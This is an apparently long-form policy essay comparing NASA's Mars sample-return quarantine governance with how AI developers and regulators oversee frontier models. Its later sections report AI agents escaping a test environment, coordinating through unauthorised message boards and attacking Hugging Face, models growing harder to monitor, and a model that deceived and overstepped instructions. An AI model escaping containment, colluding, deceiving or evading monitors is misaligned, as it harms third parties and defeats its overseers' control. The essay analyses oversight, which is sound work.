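The samples are still on Mars. In November 2023, NASA announced in *National Environmental Policy Act; Mars Sample Return Campaign* that it would go ahead with the flight parts of a joint campaign with the European Space Agency. The cost then became the main problem. A working group had estimated it in 2008 at $4.5 billion to more than $8 billion, but by 2024 NASA was citing as much as $11 billion, with the samples arriving in 2040.

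The Trump administration proposed cancelling the programme in 2025. That September NASA announced that a rock Perseverance had sampled contained "potential biosignatures", minerals that on Earth are closely associated with microbes. Tangermann called the administration's choice a massive error in *Now That NASA Found Signs of Life on Mars*. The minerals would be evidence of ancient life at most, so they do not make the samples much more dangerous, but they do make people want the samples more, which tends to make them less patient with quarantine. In January 2026 Congress passed a spending law that did not support the existing programme, though it kept some money for Mars technology. A mission launched in the next few years could not return the sample tubes to Earth before the 2030s.

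China has said it will launch its own sample return mission, Tianwen-3, around 2028. Article IX of the Outer Space Treaty applies to that mission but American directives do not, so a Martian organism could reach Earth without the U.S. government having any say.

The American plans are still the most detailed account of how a restricted return would be approved. NASA's current rules make protecting the Earth's biosphere the highest priority, a firmer rule than any the Apollo committee had. They also call for an independent review and for "relevant authorities" to accept the argument that the return is safe, but do not specify who those authorities are.

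Clement describes that argument as an assurance case. It starts with the claim that the return is sufficiently safe and breaks it into smaller claims, each supported by evidence. One is that the mission will "break the chain of contact", meaning nothing that touched Mars travels home on the outside of the container. Another is that the container will hold through landing. This structure helps a regulator because a doctor or a plant pathologist can find the weak step without being a spacecraft engineer.

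The evidence has to meet one of three standards. For stray dust, where engineers can only calculate the risk, the example is a one in 100 million chance of release. For the container, they would show by ordinary engineering methods that its chance of failing in a bad landing is about one in a million. If a system can meet neither standard because of its environment or mass, the project would use the "best available technology". This third standard needs the closest scrutiny because NASA's handbook lets the choice of technology take launch mass into account. In 1966 NASA could have argued under it that a filter needing 470 pounds of extra equipment was not available.

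Timing is the other weak point. Clement's plan puts the executive branch's outside review between the critical design review, when a project settles its detailed design, and the last safety review before launch. Reviewers who wanted a thicker container would therefore be asking for it after the design was settled. In December 2025 the process for this review was still "in development", five years after the White House promised a programme for restricted returns.

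After launch there are fewer chances to refuse approval, and refusing has greater consequences. Clement argues convincingly that the approvals should be complete before the spacecraft leaves Mars orbit, because until then it can wait for another opportunity. In the final days it would approach the Earth at about 12 kilometres a second. The capsule would be released four days after the manoeuvre that aims the spacecraft at the Earth, or 50 hours after it if the schedule slipped. There would be one backup release, a day and a half later. If neither release went ahead, the samples would stay in orbit around the Sun.

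No committee could deliberate in that time, so permission would depend on conditions agreed in advance, such as an accurate trajectory and a healthy spacecraft. This is better than Apollo's emergency clause, which set no such conditions. The outsiders would have to understand the conditions very well before accepting them, because they would not get another chance.

| Decision | Who would make it now | Outside NASA |
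|---|---|---|
| Is it a restricted return? | Head of the mission directorate, if the PPO or the safety chief concurs | COSPAR's guidelines |
| What could it do to the environment? | NASA | Agriculture and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) cooperate in the study |
| May the mission go ahead? | NASA and, if the possible effects are serious, the president | OSTP and the Council on Environmental Quality advise |
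| May the capsule land? | NASA, under conditions set before leaving Mars | Not settled |
| May the samples leave containment? | NASA, after tests for life and hazards | No standing body |

The health and agriculture agencies in the second row have a modest role. NASA's *NEPA* page for the campaign lists them as cooperating agencies, together with the Air Force and the Army, whose sites the mission would use. A cooperating agency contributes expertise and comments on drafts. The health and agriculture agencies could each try to block a release under their own quarantine laws, but, as Robinson described in 1970, those laws assume a known disease or pest.

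If a capsule landed under the present rules, NASA would decide whether its contents were safe. The safety chief and the planetary protection officer would advise the Administrator, who could ask the Academies' committee or the CDC for an opinion but would not have to follow it. The president could overrule the Administrator. In July 1969, by contrast, NASA had a duty to consult the other agencies.

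NASA can choose to bring in outside judgement. In a 2024 study of whether ultraviolet light could sterilise Martian material, it used a team drawn from inside and outside the agency that was independent of both the science directorate and the sample return project's planetary protection engineers.

The question is even more open for astronauts returning from Mars. Benardini and colleagues accept that crews will inevitably be exposed to Martian material, and in 2025 NASA was starting to define its "risk posture" on back contamination. Their slides define this term as the limits of risk that an organisation's leaders will accept to achieve their objectives. That definition is normal for a project that risks its own money and hardware, but here the leaders would be accepting a risk for everyone else. Nobody outside NASA yet has a formal part in setting the limit.

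## Safety teams inside AI developers: who they report to and what they can stop

When NASA's leaders decide how much risk of back contamination to accept, they decide for everyone else on Earth too. OpenAI makes a similar decision each time it releases a powerful AI model. Its chief executive, or someone the chief executive picks, is responsible for "accepting any residual risks".

OpenAI is a frontier AI developer, a company that trains the most capable general AI models. It also tests those models for danger and sells them, so its safety staff are in roughly the position of the Planetary Protection Officer (PPO), who works for the agency that flies the missions. The feared harms are different, because a model might help someone make a biological weapon, break into computers by itself, or escape the control of the people running it.

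### How OpenAI decides on a release

The procedure is in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, which the company last rewrote in April 2025. It covers three kinds of ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model reaches the High threshold if it would significantly increase an existing danger of severe harm, and the Critical threshold if it could create a new kind of danger with no precedent. A release goes through six steps:

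1. Staff run automated tests. They use a version of the model that almost never refuses dangerous requests, so that the results come close to what a determined attacker could get out of it.
2. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of employees. It decides whether the model has reached a threshold or needs deeper study, such as laboratory experiments by outside evaluators.
3. If the model has reached a threshold, staff write a second report on how it could cause severe harm, what protections exist, how well they work and how much risk remains.
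4. The group recommends release, asks for more tests of the protections, or recommends changes.
5. The chief executive or a delegate decides.
6. A committee of the board can review the decision, and the board can reverse it.

OpenAI treats a test result as the minimum a model can do, because users may later find better ways to draw out its abilities. In OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a May 2026 document on how it meets Californian and European law, the company says it has treated models as over a threshold when it could not rule out that they were. This is more cautious than the Apollo committee's plan, which had no section on missed organisms.

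The advisory group is instructed to strive for recommendations that are "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk. The Apollo committee similarly promised to avoid "undue hardship on NASA". Neither aim is unreasonable, but in both cases the regulator took on worrying about the schedule, which plenty of other people were already doing.

### An advisory group that leaders can bypass

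| Body | Who appoints it | Power over a release |
|---|---|---|
| Safety Advisory Group | OpenAI's leadership, for one-year terms | Assesses the model and gives advice |
| Chief executive or delegate | The board appoints the chief executive | Decides, and provides the resources for safeguards |
| Safety and Security Committee | The OpenAI Foundation's board, from its directors | Reviews decisions and can demand reports |

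The advisory group has less formal power than the Apollo committee had. In 1967 NASA had to consult the other agencies before releasing astronauts or rocks, unless their committee members had unanimously agreed. OpenAI's leaders can decide without the advisory group taking part, and the framework states that the group cannot "filibuster".

The chief executive's side also controls who gives the advice. Leadership picks the group's chair, who makes any final decisions the group needs to make. The rules don't mention removing a member early, but a member who argued against a release in March could be gone by the following spring because nobody renewed the appointment. *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly* (2025) pointed out that the framework does not name the members. By contrast, David Sencer was publicly known as the chair of the Apollo committee, so a reporter could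 ask him about it.

OpenAI keeps a record of the group's decisions and reasoning, and employees can ask for a summary. For major releases, the company promises to publish its test results and its own reasons for going ahead, possibly with redactions. It does not promise to publish the group's advice, so outsiders might not be able to tell whether a release followed it. Apollo's dissenters could at least send a separate report to other departments.

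Under its newer governance framework, OpenAI will not deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels unless it adds protections that reduce the risk enough. But for the details of who decides, the newer framework refers to the older one, which gives the chief executive the job of accepting the remaining risk, so the ban depends on the judgement of the person it is supposed to restrain.

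### The board committee

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has more formal power. OpenAI created it in May 2024, and its early members included the company's chief scientist and head of security (Carrier Management, 2024). That September, OpenAI made the committee independent and gave it authority to delay launches, according to Peters in *Openai independent safety board stop model releases*. Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, left the committee.

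The committee now belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the charity that controls the business. OpenAI restructured in October 2025, after the attorneys general of California and Delaware spent a year reviewing the plan. According to the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026), the company made 20 concessions to them. The one the group considers most important requires the business's directors to consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests, in safety and security decisions.

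NASA has nothing quite like this, and no rule stopped its Administrator from weighing the end-of-decade deadline against the filter on the capsule's vent. Outsiders can't easily tell, though, whether a director has really disregarded money. The Foundation also holds a large stake in the company, so its charitable work benefits when the company does well.

The committee's other problem is that it depends on company leadership for information. Peters reported that leadership would brief it on safety evaluations before major releases. The committee can demand more, but it has to know that there is something to ask about. One remedy is to appoint directors who know the subject well, as the OpenAI Foundation did when it added Paul Christiano to its board and to the committee. Christiano led OpenAI's research on alignment, the work of making AI systems behave as people intend, from 2017 to 2021.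 He is also a senior adviser at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, where he will stay out of all matters involving OpenAI and all evaluations of models, so the government loses his help on those questions.

### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, works from its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4 of which took effect on 8 July. The company writes Risk Reports, which go further than the usual documents about a model's tests. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, they give both the overall risk and the marginal risk, which is the risk Anthropic adds to what other companies are already doing. They also explain why Anthropic decided to go ahead.

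The distinction matters because companies can use marginal risk to justify releases that together add much more risk. Suppose five companies each release a model that adds one in a thousand to the yearly chance of a disaster. Each company's share is small, but together they add about one in two hundred. Anthropic's policy requires both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust to approve a decision to proceed that rests partly on marginal risk.

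Anthropic's trust is unusual. When the company described it in 2023, the trust had five trustees, whom Anthropic had tried to insulate from any financial interest in its success, and was due to elect a majority of the board within four years. Anthropic's own board chose the first trustees, but the ability to elect directors gives trustees power over the chief executive that Sencer never had over NASA's Administrator. Since April 2026 the trust has also been able to request outside review of Risk Reports and approve the choice of reviewers, according to Signal and Syntax's *Anthropic updates its Responsible Scaling Policy to expand external review* (2026).

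A Responsible Scaling Officer handles the policy day to day. In October 2024 Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the company's chief science officer, took the job. As a co-founder, he is harder to remove than an ordinary safety manager. But he also stands to gain from the company's growth, and he was helping to run the research he had to police, much as NASA's head of science once did.

OpenAI's rules let it relax its protections if another developer releases a dangerous model without comparable ones. It must first judge that this would not meaningfully raise the overall risk, and it must admit the change publicly and stay more protective than the rival. A similar clause at NASA could have justified a looser quarantine for Apollo if a Soviet crew had come home from the Moon without one. The public admission is the best part of the rule because it lets others dispute the reasoning.

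In 2025, Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, relied on internal councils to approve its plans when a model came close to having a dangerous ability. These councils had the same basic limit as OpenAI's advisory group because they were also part of the company, although several councils are harder for one executive to pack than a single committee.

Staff need a way to report suspected violations of their company's own rules. Anthropic's *Voluntary commitments* describes an emergency alert system, a general forum for concerns and an anonymous channel for reporting possible violations of the scaling policy. OpenAI has a policy for raising concerns and promises to investigate reports. These arrangements are better than what the former PPO had for the Mars 2020 complaint, but even anonymous reports still go to the company they are about.

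### A promise of computing power

AI safety teams need computing power to run experiments on the models they worry about, much as the people who tested Moon rocks needed a laboratory building. Product teams and researchers training the next model want the same computers.

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a superalignment team to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people, and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then, spread over four years. Its leaders, chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, both left in May 2024. OpenAI then disbanded the team less than a year after creating it and moved some of its members to other groups, according to CNBC reporting cited by Carrier Management. Leike wrote publicly that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power.

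This is a departing manager's account, and managers usually think their teams deserve more. But the promise was weak even if OpenAI meant it. OpenAI had four years to provide the promised fifth of its computing power and could have provided most of it in the last year, so nobody could have shown a breach after ten months. No one outside the company could enforce the promise. An organization can easily create a team like this when a danger is in the news and close it later. NASA's first Office of Life Sciences, for example, lasted less than two years.

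### Delay and departure in 2025

In April 2025 the official in charge of catastrophic risk at OpenAI stepped down. A spokesperson said that Sandhini Agarwal had already been leading the Safety Advisory Group for two months. The handover may have been ordinary, but outsiders learned of it about two months later, through a journalist's questions.

That summer OpenAI twice postponed a model that anyone would have been able to download. Once the files are public the company can't take them back, which makes such a release a bit like opening the capsule at sea. Altman attributed the second, indefinite delay to safety, according to The Hans India's *Sam Altman Confirms Indefinite Delay of OpenAI's Open-Source Model Over Safety*. The delay put OpenAI at a disadvantage, since the Chinese company Moonshot AI had released a strong rival model only hours earlier. But it doesn't show much about the safety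 team's power, because Altman made the announcement, and his hint in June at something "unexpected and quite amazing" tied to the model led to speculation about other motives.

### Who runs safety at OpenAI?

In July 2026 Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety, was leaving. Stan (2026) reported in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* that the company was merging its safety and research work under a new vice president. Chen (2026) likewise described his replacement as an executive in charge of both in *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*.

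Having a safety team report to a research vice president has some advantages. Safety staff who work alongside researchers hear about a new training method while it is still an idea, and a vice president with a research budget can find computing power for them. NASA had a similar arrangement before 2017, when its planetary protection officer worked for the head of science. The drawback is that the vice president hears about research goals every day, but about catastrophic risks mostly when someone wants to slow something down.

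A dispute followed over OpenAI's Preparedness team, which assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. In August, *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July and presented the change as streamlining before it sold shares to the public. The next day, an OpenAI spokesperson said, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," and added that the research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. Constantin added the denial to the article and conceded that the publication should have asked for comment first.

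Both sides describe separate leaders for separate dangers, but they disagree on whether the result still counts as a team. Constantin's view that no single team now had the whole picture goes a bit far, since Jain presumably has it, but one manager with many other duties is a poor substitute for a group that meets every day. Some dangers also cross the boundaries. For example, a model that hacks well and ignores its instructions is a problem for both the cybersecurity specialists and the alignment researchers.

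### An escape before anyone asked for release

In July, weeks before the reported change to the team, OpenAI's models got out of a test environment, reached the open internet and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models.

The release procedure could have done little about this, because nobody had yet proposed to release anything. OpenAI's framework mostly covers deployment, and applies during development only if the company's own forecasts suggest a severe risk at that stage or if the model has reached the Critical threshold. Apollo's planners made a similar mistake. They built elaborate barriers around the laboratory in Houston, but the capsule vented its cabin air over the Pacific before any sample reached the building.

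In OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, the company acknowledged that its monitoring had not covered all the training and other runs in which models used tools. It described several changes:

- It paused for two weeks the reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, of its latest models meant for release.
- It put its largest planned run of that kind on hold until smaller runs had produced more evidence that the models behaved.
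- It required strict isolation for work involving its next model, Astra, and for other cybersecurity work. Many jobs stayed paused until they met the new standard, and safety research moved first.
- It added automatic monitors, which start by inspecting the model's internal activity as it produces each fragment of text. They pass anything suspicious to more powerful systems that look at what the model did and why.

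This is a company statement, but it contains admissions that a company rarely volunteers, such as the "great cost and delays" to its research. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) covered the same changes and reported that the company insisted they were not simply a reaction to the break-in.

The new monitoring gives safety staff a more useful power than anything in the release procedure. When the monitors flag a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system alerts the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. Under the release procedure, by contrast, leaders can go ahead while the advisory group is still in doubt. The power to pause probably won't be properly tested until the first expensive false alarm, and the statement doesn't explain what happens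 if a research manager disagrees with a pause.

OpenAI estimates that monitoring models takes about 20 percent as much computing power as running them. The superalignment team was also supposed to get 20 percent, but of the company's stock of computing power for research. The monitoring commitment is sturdier because the computing power it requires rises automatically with the activity being monitored.

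### Astra: one release and one refusal

OpenAI wrote in its 2025 framework that it had no models at the Critical level and that it expected to update the framework again before any model reached that level. On 7 August 2026 it decided that Astra might have critical abilities in cybersecurity. Eleven days later it was still rewriting the framework and acknowledged that it needed a broader approach.

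On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model met the threshold. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Two days later, OpenAI released it as GPT-6 Astra. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company had significantly strengthened the protections against harmful hacking. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) reported that OpenAI limited access to businesses at first so that they could fix their own weaknesses. Anthropic had earlier restricted the release of its Mythos model.

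A limited release is a sensible middle course, and one NASA did not have, since a capsule either returns to Earth or doesn't. OpenAI had also been gathering evidence for nearly four weeks. But outsiders had two days between the announcement that the model was Critical and its release, whereas the Apollo committee certified the Houston laboratory 41 days before launch, which was itself very late. The company also made its first decision about a Critical model while it was replacing the rules for such models. A PPO who approved a Mars sample return in those circumstances would face serious questions about the decision.

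The best evidence that safety findings can stop a release came on 28 September, when OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). Jain's reasons, as summarised in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026), were that the model had done badly on alignment tests, deceived more than earlier models, and was more inclined to overstep its instructions to finish a task.

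The refusal to release the model deserves credit. NASA never cancelled a landing over quarantine, and Sencer's committee decided against even recommending a delay. But the refusal was probably easier than it looks, because OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra less than four weeks earlier and still had a product to sell. Holding back a model would take more independence if the company had nothing else to offer and a rival was ahead.

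Jackson objects that a private company should not be making this decision at all, however well it chose. The company could have decided the other way the next day. Outsiders also find it hard to tell whether a safety team won an argument or the chief executive already agreed with it. Under the framework, Altman or his delegate had the authority to decide, and Jain's role was to supply the evidence.

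### Three dismissals

In autumn 2026 OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, who worked on safety and alignment. They gave their side in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council.

They were responding to accusations that they said were circulating. They denied leaking information to the press about new model designs that would be harder to monitor, and said the leak had hurt their work on limiting such designs. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, an independent evaluator that investigated the Hugging Face attack. He and Balesni said their dealings with outside organisations were part of their jobs, at a time when the company was still writing the rules. Wang had accidentally clicked on a sensitive message in an executive's email, which she had once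 had legitimate access to, and wrote that she had reported it within minutes.

The letter gives one side of a dispute, and the three people who wrote it have an obvious interest in it. Companies do have fair reasons to dismiss staff who mishandle confidential material, and the accusations could be partly true. The three worried most about the effect on those who stayed. If conduct that was normal one month can end a career the next, a careful employee will talk less to outside experts and may hesitate to object to anything.

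The weakness in OpenAI's arrangement here is job security for safety staff. The three wrote to the bodies that oversee safety only after they had lost their jobs, and the decision-making rules in the Preparedness Framework give neither the committee nor the advisory group a say when the company dismisses safety staff. A modest reform would require the board committee to review any such dismissal before it took effect. Staff who had broken the rules could still be dismissed, but executives could not act alone to remove someone who might hold up their releases.

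### The case for keeping safety teams inside

The same events also show why internal teams are worth keeping. OpenAI's staff test a version of each model without most of its refusals, and they use monitors to track the model's internal activity while it works. An outside inspector would need the company's permission, its computers and a good deal of its staff's time to do either. An outside body may also be too slow. The Apollo committee and NASA argued over the capsule's vent from April 1966 to May 1969, but a model that is breaking into another company's systems has to be stopped quickly.

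Internal safety teams also have knowledge that outsiders lack. Korbak had worked on finding out why Astra-class models had become harder to monitor through their written reasoning, which would have been nearly impossible without access to the training process. Pacing AI development also has support inside the company. Korbak and colleagues mention that 394 OpenAI employees had signed a petition called Pacing the Frontier. Levinthal's condition for effective contamination rules, a widespread belief in the danger, may therefore be easier to meet in AI companies than it was in Apollo.

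The best argument for centralising contamination control at NASA, that engineers plan better for their own requirements, applies here too. For example, engineers built OpenAI's monitoring into the system that runs the models, whereas an outside regulator's demand for it might never have been met, like the filter that was always too heavy to fit. OpenAI's latest account, *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, sets out protections by stage, beginning with the containment of models during research, the stage at which the July escape happened.

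### Internal audit

A safety team that helps design protections is badly placed to judge whether they work. Large companies often deal with this problem through an internal audit department, which checks whether other staff follow the company's procedures and whether those procedures are adequate. Its head normally reports to a committee of the board so that the executives under review can't suppress the findings.

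Internal auditors at an AI company might check whether the Safety Advisory Group had seen all the test results, including unfavorable ones, whether every run that needed monitoring had it, and whether the company had met the conditions attached to an earlier release. They would not decide whether a model was safe. In June 2026, someone employed to compare OpenAI's monitoring with its list of risky runs could have found the gap before the models did. According to its governance framework, OpenAI has legal and compliance reviews of its risk management, but a review by a department that answers to the chief executive is weaker than one that goes to the board.

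The team that harshly criticised Apollo's Houston laboratory in late 1968 came almost entirely from NASA, which suggests that insiders can be blunt when their job is to look for faults. The trouble came later, when nobody independent checked the repairs.

An auditor who only checks compliance can miss the main problem, because the approved plan may itself be flawed, as it was in Apollo 11's recovery. Auditors therefore need permission to criticise the rules as well as the people following them, and a boss who can protect them. At OpenAI that boss would most naturally be the Safety and Security Committee, which can already demand any report from the company's leaders but relies on them to write it. Outside assessors began work inside the company in November, as OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes, but they are temporary and have an agreed scope. An audit department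 would remain after they left, and if the committee alone could hire and fire the department's head, that person could tell the committee which reports to request.

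## Outside auditors and regulators of AI developers, and how far the comparison holds

An American company doesn't need anyone's permission to release a frontier AI model. Outsiders can test the model if the developer gives them access, read what the developer publishes, and go to court after its release. Several governments and groups now do some of this.

| Check, as of December 2026 | Legal force | Who pays | Power to stop a model |
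|---|---|---|---|
| Auditors under the White House accord | None | The companies that hire them | None |
| California's frontier AI law | Yes, since January 2026 | Companies pay to comply, the state to enforce | None in advance, penalties afterwards |
| New York's frontier AI law | Yes, from January 2027 | Much the same | None in advance, penalties afterwards |
| European Union's AI Act and code of practice | The act binds, the code is voluntary | Companies pay outside evaluators, the EU pays its regulators | Yes, within the EU market |
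| American and British testing institutes | None | Taxpayers | None |
| Invited investigators, such as METR | Only what the company agrees to | Donors, with free computing from the company | None |
| A state attorney general | Yes | The state | A court can order changes after the event |

### A one-page accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX's xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that the accord calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. Trump called it "morally binding", which means no court would enforce it. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles,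 2026) reports that the vice president praised the choice to work with AI companies instead of regulating them. The text leaves room for later "laws or regulations", and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called it only "a start".

The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the companies met the government's AI task force. A Reuters story, The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, gives the commitments that followed:

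- By 31 December 2026, each company will form an internal team and hire an outside auditor to monitor model safety. It will also announce how it plans to introduce technical controls that keep models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways.
- By 31 January 2027, it will have minimum internal standards for those controls.
- By the same day, it will "aim to" have an independent committee of its board meet to review compliance.

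Auditors may therefore be in place up to a month before the standards are. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. None of the published commitments lets an auditor delay a release. OpenAI and Anthropic already have safety teams, so the promise to form one requires little new from them.

An audit can still be useful when the client pays for it, as publicly traded companies do for audits of their accounts. But in 2002, after accounting frauds at Enron and other companies, Congress required a committee of the board to hire the auditor and a separate body to inspect auditors' work. The accord's deadlines impose neither requirement, although the board committees could start hiring the auditors without waiting for a law.

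Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, attended the December meeting. The director would have to review a Mars sample return under the 1977 directive, but has no such duty for an AI model that a private company builds.

### California, New York and the people inside

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has more force. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025, a year after he vetoed a stricter bill that would have required yearly outside audits. The largest developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services and send it summaries of the catastrophic risks they see in using models internally. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

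A developer can now break the law by violating its own published rules, and it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days of any important change. Since the company still writes the rules, it can make violations less likely by promising little. NASA's planetary protection directives have the same flaw, and no attorney general can fine NASA for ignoring them.

SB 53 did not cover the first serious incident, the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*), and Scott Wiener, the state senator behind both bills, called that a mistake. As Newsom signed it, the law counts a loss of control as a critical incident only if someone dies or is injured. It also counts a model that deceives its developer to evade monitoring, but only if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The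 drafters had pictured a disaster with casualties, much as the drafters of the 1960s quarantine laws had pictured a named disease. In August OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law, which it had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

SB 53 also protects whistleblowers, but late amendments narrowed the group it covers, according to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025). The signed version covers employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents. An engineer on a product team who notices something alarming is probably not covered, and neither is a contractor. The law protects reports to the attorney general, federal authorities and certain people within the company, but it does not obviously protect an employee who talks to an outside evaluator. That gap matters for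 people like Tomek Korbak, who was METR's contact at OpenAI before his dismissal.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and creates an oversight office in the state's financial regulator. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Legislators dropped a whistleblower section before passing the bill, so employees must rely on the state's general labour law. Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law. All three states concentrate on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports (AEI, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026), and none of them licenses models.

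*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) argues that California's choices in applying its law will matter well beyond the state. Congress could cut those choices short by overriding state laws. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, has written that winning the AI race means clearing away "bureaucratic hurdles" from state legislatures, according to CGTN (2026).

### Europe's code of practice

The European Union's AI Act puts duties on the developers of general-purpose models, and stricter ones on the developers of the most capable models. In 2025, outside experts drafted a voluntary code of practice for the European Commission that describes how companies can meet these duties. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, and Meta refused. Companies that don't sign must show in some other way that they comply.

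Signatories promise to bring in independent outside evaluators unless the new model is about as safe as one that has already been through the process, or they look for qualified evaluators and can't find any. The second exception is awkward because few people are qualified and many of them work for developers.

The act itself is much tougher. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, run its own tests, and ask a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide sales for refusing. For a hypothetical company selling $30 billion a year, the maximum fine would be $900 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California.

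But these powers mostly concern models that a company puts on the European market. The model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face was a research model that OpenAI didn't intend to sell.

### Government testers

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation in the US Commerce Department and Britain's AI Security Institute both test frontier models before release, by agreement with the developers. Taxpayers fund them, so their staff don't depend on the companies for a salary, and they can draw on secret knowledge about weapons that the companies lack. If a company refuses access or ignores a bad result, they can do little more than tell ministers or the public.

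The American centre is also part of a department whose main job is to help American business. Its conflict of interest is milder than the Atomic Energy Commission's because the centre does not enforce any rules.

The United States briefly had a firmer rule. A 2023 order by President Biden required AI companies to share safety test results with the government, but Trump scrapped it on his first day back in office, according to CGTN. The requirement had lasted less than fifteen months. Trump's June 2026 order instead told the Treasury and two security agencies to work with industry on a voluntary basis to find and fix software flaws.

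### Six days at OpenAI

Outside investigations of AI incidents currently depend on developers keeping records and granting access, as the attack on Hugging Face shows. About 1,200 OpenAI agents (AI models carrying out tasks on their own) made contact with one another during a test that should have kept them apart, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Soon after OpenAI disclosed it, METR called on AI companies to keep records of such incidents and to let independent researchers investigate the worst, or at least review the company's findings, The Decoder reported.

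OpenAI invited METR in. On 29 July it agreed terms with two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. The three describe those terms with unusual frankness. According to Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, the arrangement worked like this:

- Questions. They answered seven, on matters such as which models took part, how the agents reasoned and whether they hid their actions. OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether the nature of the test had contributed. They did not cover how training had produced the behaviour, whether it fitted a wider pattern, how well OpenAI's safeguards worked or whether its repairs were adequate.
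- Dates. OpenAI set the period as 26 June to 13 July. Its agents had been using unauthorised message boards since May, and they went on compromising OpenAI's own systems after 13 July.
- Access. The three worked on OpenAI's premises for six days and spoke with nine of its researchers. They read about 1,300 unedited records of agents' work, including the agents' written reasoning, but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves.
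- Money. They took no payment, but used about $400,000 of free credits for OpenAI's models.
- Publication. They could describe the scope and terms whatever happened. Beyond that, OpenAI could remove any information that wasn't already public.

The investigators' access improved over time. OpenAI first planned a two-day visit and supplied about 285 records, chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the investigators complained in drafts about gaps, OpenAI invited them back twice and gave them a much fuller set, which they estimate covers slightly over 90 percent of the agents' activity on the main message board that week. They could check OpenAI's account against raw evidence, whereas the Interagency Committee on Back Contamination (ICBC) accepted NASA's word in 1966 that a filter on the capsule's vent was impractical.

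The investigators could not run the model behind about 95 percent of the agents. OpenAI said it had shut the model off from its own researchers too. That may have been prudent, but it left the investigators roughly in the position of a microbiologist who has a laboratory's notebooks but no culture. They also had far too much material to read in six days, so they handed most of it to GPT-5.6 Sol, the OpenAI model behind the other 5 percent of the agents. Sol made mistakes, its summaries tended to favor the attackers, and it might have misled the investigators in ways they couldn't detect. OpenAI also controlled how fast they could work, and raised their limit tenfold between the first visit and the last.

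OpenAI's power to redact the report did less harm than it might have. According to a statement at the top of the report, OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions except where the text notes it. The investigators' private report to the company quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, and OpenAI allowed 30 word for word in the public one. But the investigators also changed some of the emphasis and tone after other comments from OpenAI. In a footnote they admit that worry about discouraging companies from inviting researchers in future affected some of their judgement calls. They stand by their findings, which are unflattering to OpenAI. Still, investigators who depend on future invitations have a reason to be polite, and Briggs Phillips must have felt a similar pressure in Houston.

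OpenAI published its own account the same day, 26 August, and the investigators had not seen it beforehand. After both reports were out, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) still listed things the company had not disclosed.

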